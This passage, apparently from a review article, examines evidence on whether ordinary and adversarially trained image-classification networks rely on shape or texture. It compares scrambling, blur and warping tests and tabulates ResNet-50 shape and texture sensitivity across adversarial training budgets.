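By this measure, the ordinary ResNet-50 relies most on local shape. But the comparison is fair only if the two treatments are equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, a similar bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, while 6×6 scrambling left 18% of the shape. Scrambling also creates false edges between patches. When Burgert's team drew the edges from an 8×8 scramble onto unscrambled photographs, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54% of its accuracy. With the patches scrambled as well, it kept 7%, so the false edges explain only part of the loss. The same problem affects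 Chen and colleagues' scrambling test, which included 8×8 grids.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the strength of the treatments. They described each picture with a fixed set of handcrafted measurements and computed $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by a treatment is

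$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}.$$

If a treatment lowers $J$ from 2 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the picture. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture.

Matching may not be the main reason for the reversal. Before any matching, with each treatment at one fixed setting, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping (ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under warping). Replacing scrambling with warping, which creates no false edges, probably explains part of the difference. Blur also weakens edges, so it removes some local shape along with the texture. Both sets of results are consistent with ordinary networks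 relying on fine local detail, which these methods can't cleanly separate into shape and texture.

### Which claims about robust networks hold

Kim and colleagues report results for adversarially trained networks, unlike Burgert and colleagues or Jiang and colleagues. Their test uses ten classes that are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Shape pictures show white contours on black, and texture pictures show rearranged patches from inside the object. They measure a network's sensitivity to each cue by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the correct class, so a picture scores 1 if the network ranks the correct class first and 0.5 if it ranks it second. The table compares the results for several ResNet-50s with their cue-conflict shape bias.

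| Training | Cue-conflict shape bias | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 1 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 3 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, l2 budget 5 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Photographs and stylised pictures | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

The results support the claim that adversarially trained networks classify by shape more often when shape and texture conflict. Shape bias rises steadily with the l2 training budget, and the value at a budget of 3 is almost the same as Chen and colleagues'. But the broader claim that these networks are better at recognising shape does not hold in general. Their sensitivity to contours is higher than the ordinary network's at the smallest training budgets (0.66 at an l2 budget of 0.05 and 0.60 at an l-infinity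 budget of 0.5/255), but it is lower at every l2 budget in the table, and lowest at the largest. Training that includes stylised pictures raises contour sensitivity more than any of the adversarial training does.

Chen and colleagues' results on silhouettes and black-and-white pictures still hold, because they don't depend on cue conflict. They are consistent with the new test if robust networks recognise filled shapes better than outlines. The sketch results fit this explanation. Kihara and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 2.4 points lower than the ordinary one on sketches, while a network trained partly on stylised pictures scored 7.1 points higher. Robust networks would do better with filled shapes if they relied on coarse patterns, because a silhouette keeps a photograph's large dark and light regions, which a line drawing loses. In that case, a robust network might not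 recognise line drawings well even if its input gradients look like them.

Robust networks also lose little sensitivity to texture in this test, even though they usually favour shape over texture when the two conflict. This may be because the patches show strong, clear textures, while many textures in the cue-conflict pictures are hard even for people to recognise. Adversarial training may therefore discard faint patterns and keep strong ones, whether they belong to shape or texture.

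The claim that robust networks *rely* more on shape needs to be measured again. Kim and colleagues found no significant change in the balance between shape and texture sensitivity across 12 adversarially trained networks (p = 0.49). This is weak evidence that adversarial training leaves the balance unchanged, because they had assumed it should and counted the result as evidence that their test works. When they used less distinctive classes, the change was significant (p = 0.006). On the same networks, Burgert and colleagues' benchmark also showed a highly significant change (p = 0.000002), while an older test with textured silhouettes showed no significant change (p = 0.47).

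A better measurement would test ordinary and robust networks on photographs altered by blur and warping of matched strength, using only photographs that both networks classify correctly by similar relative margins before the alteration. Otherwise, a robust network could seem to rely heavily on whichever cue the experimenter removes, only because it was less certain about the original photographs.
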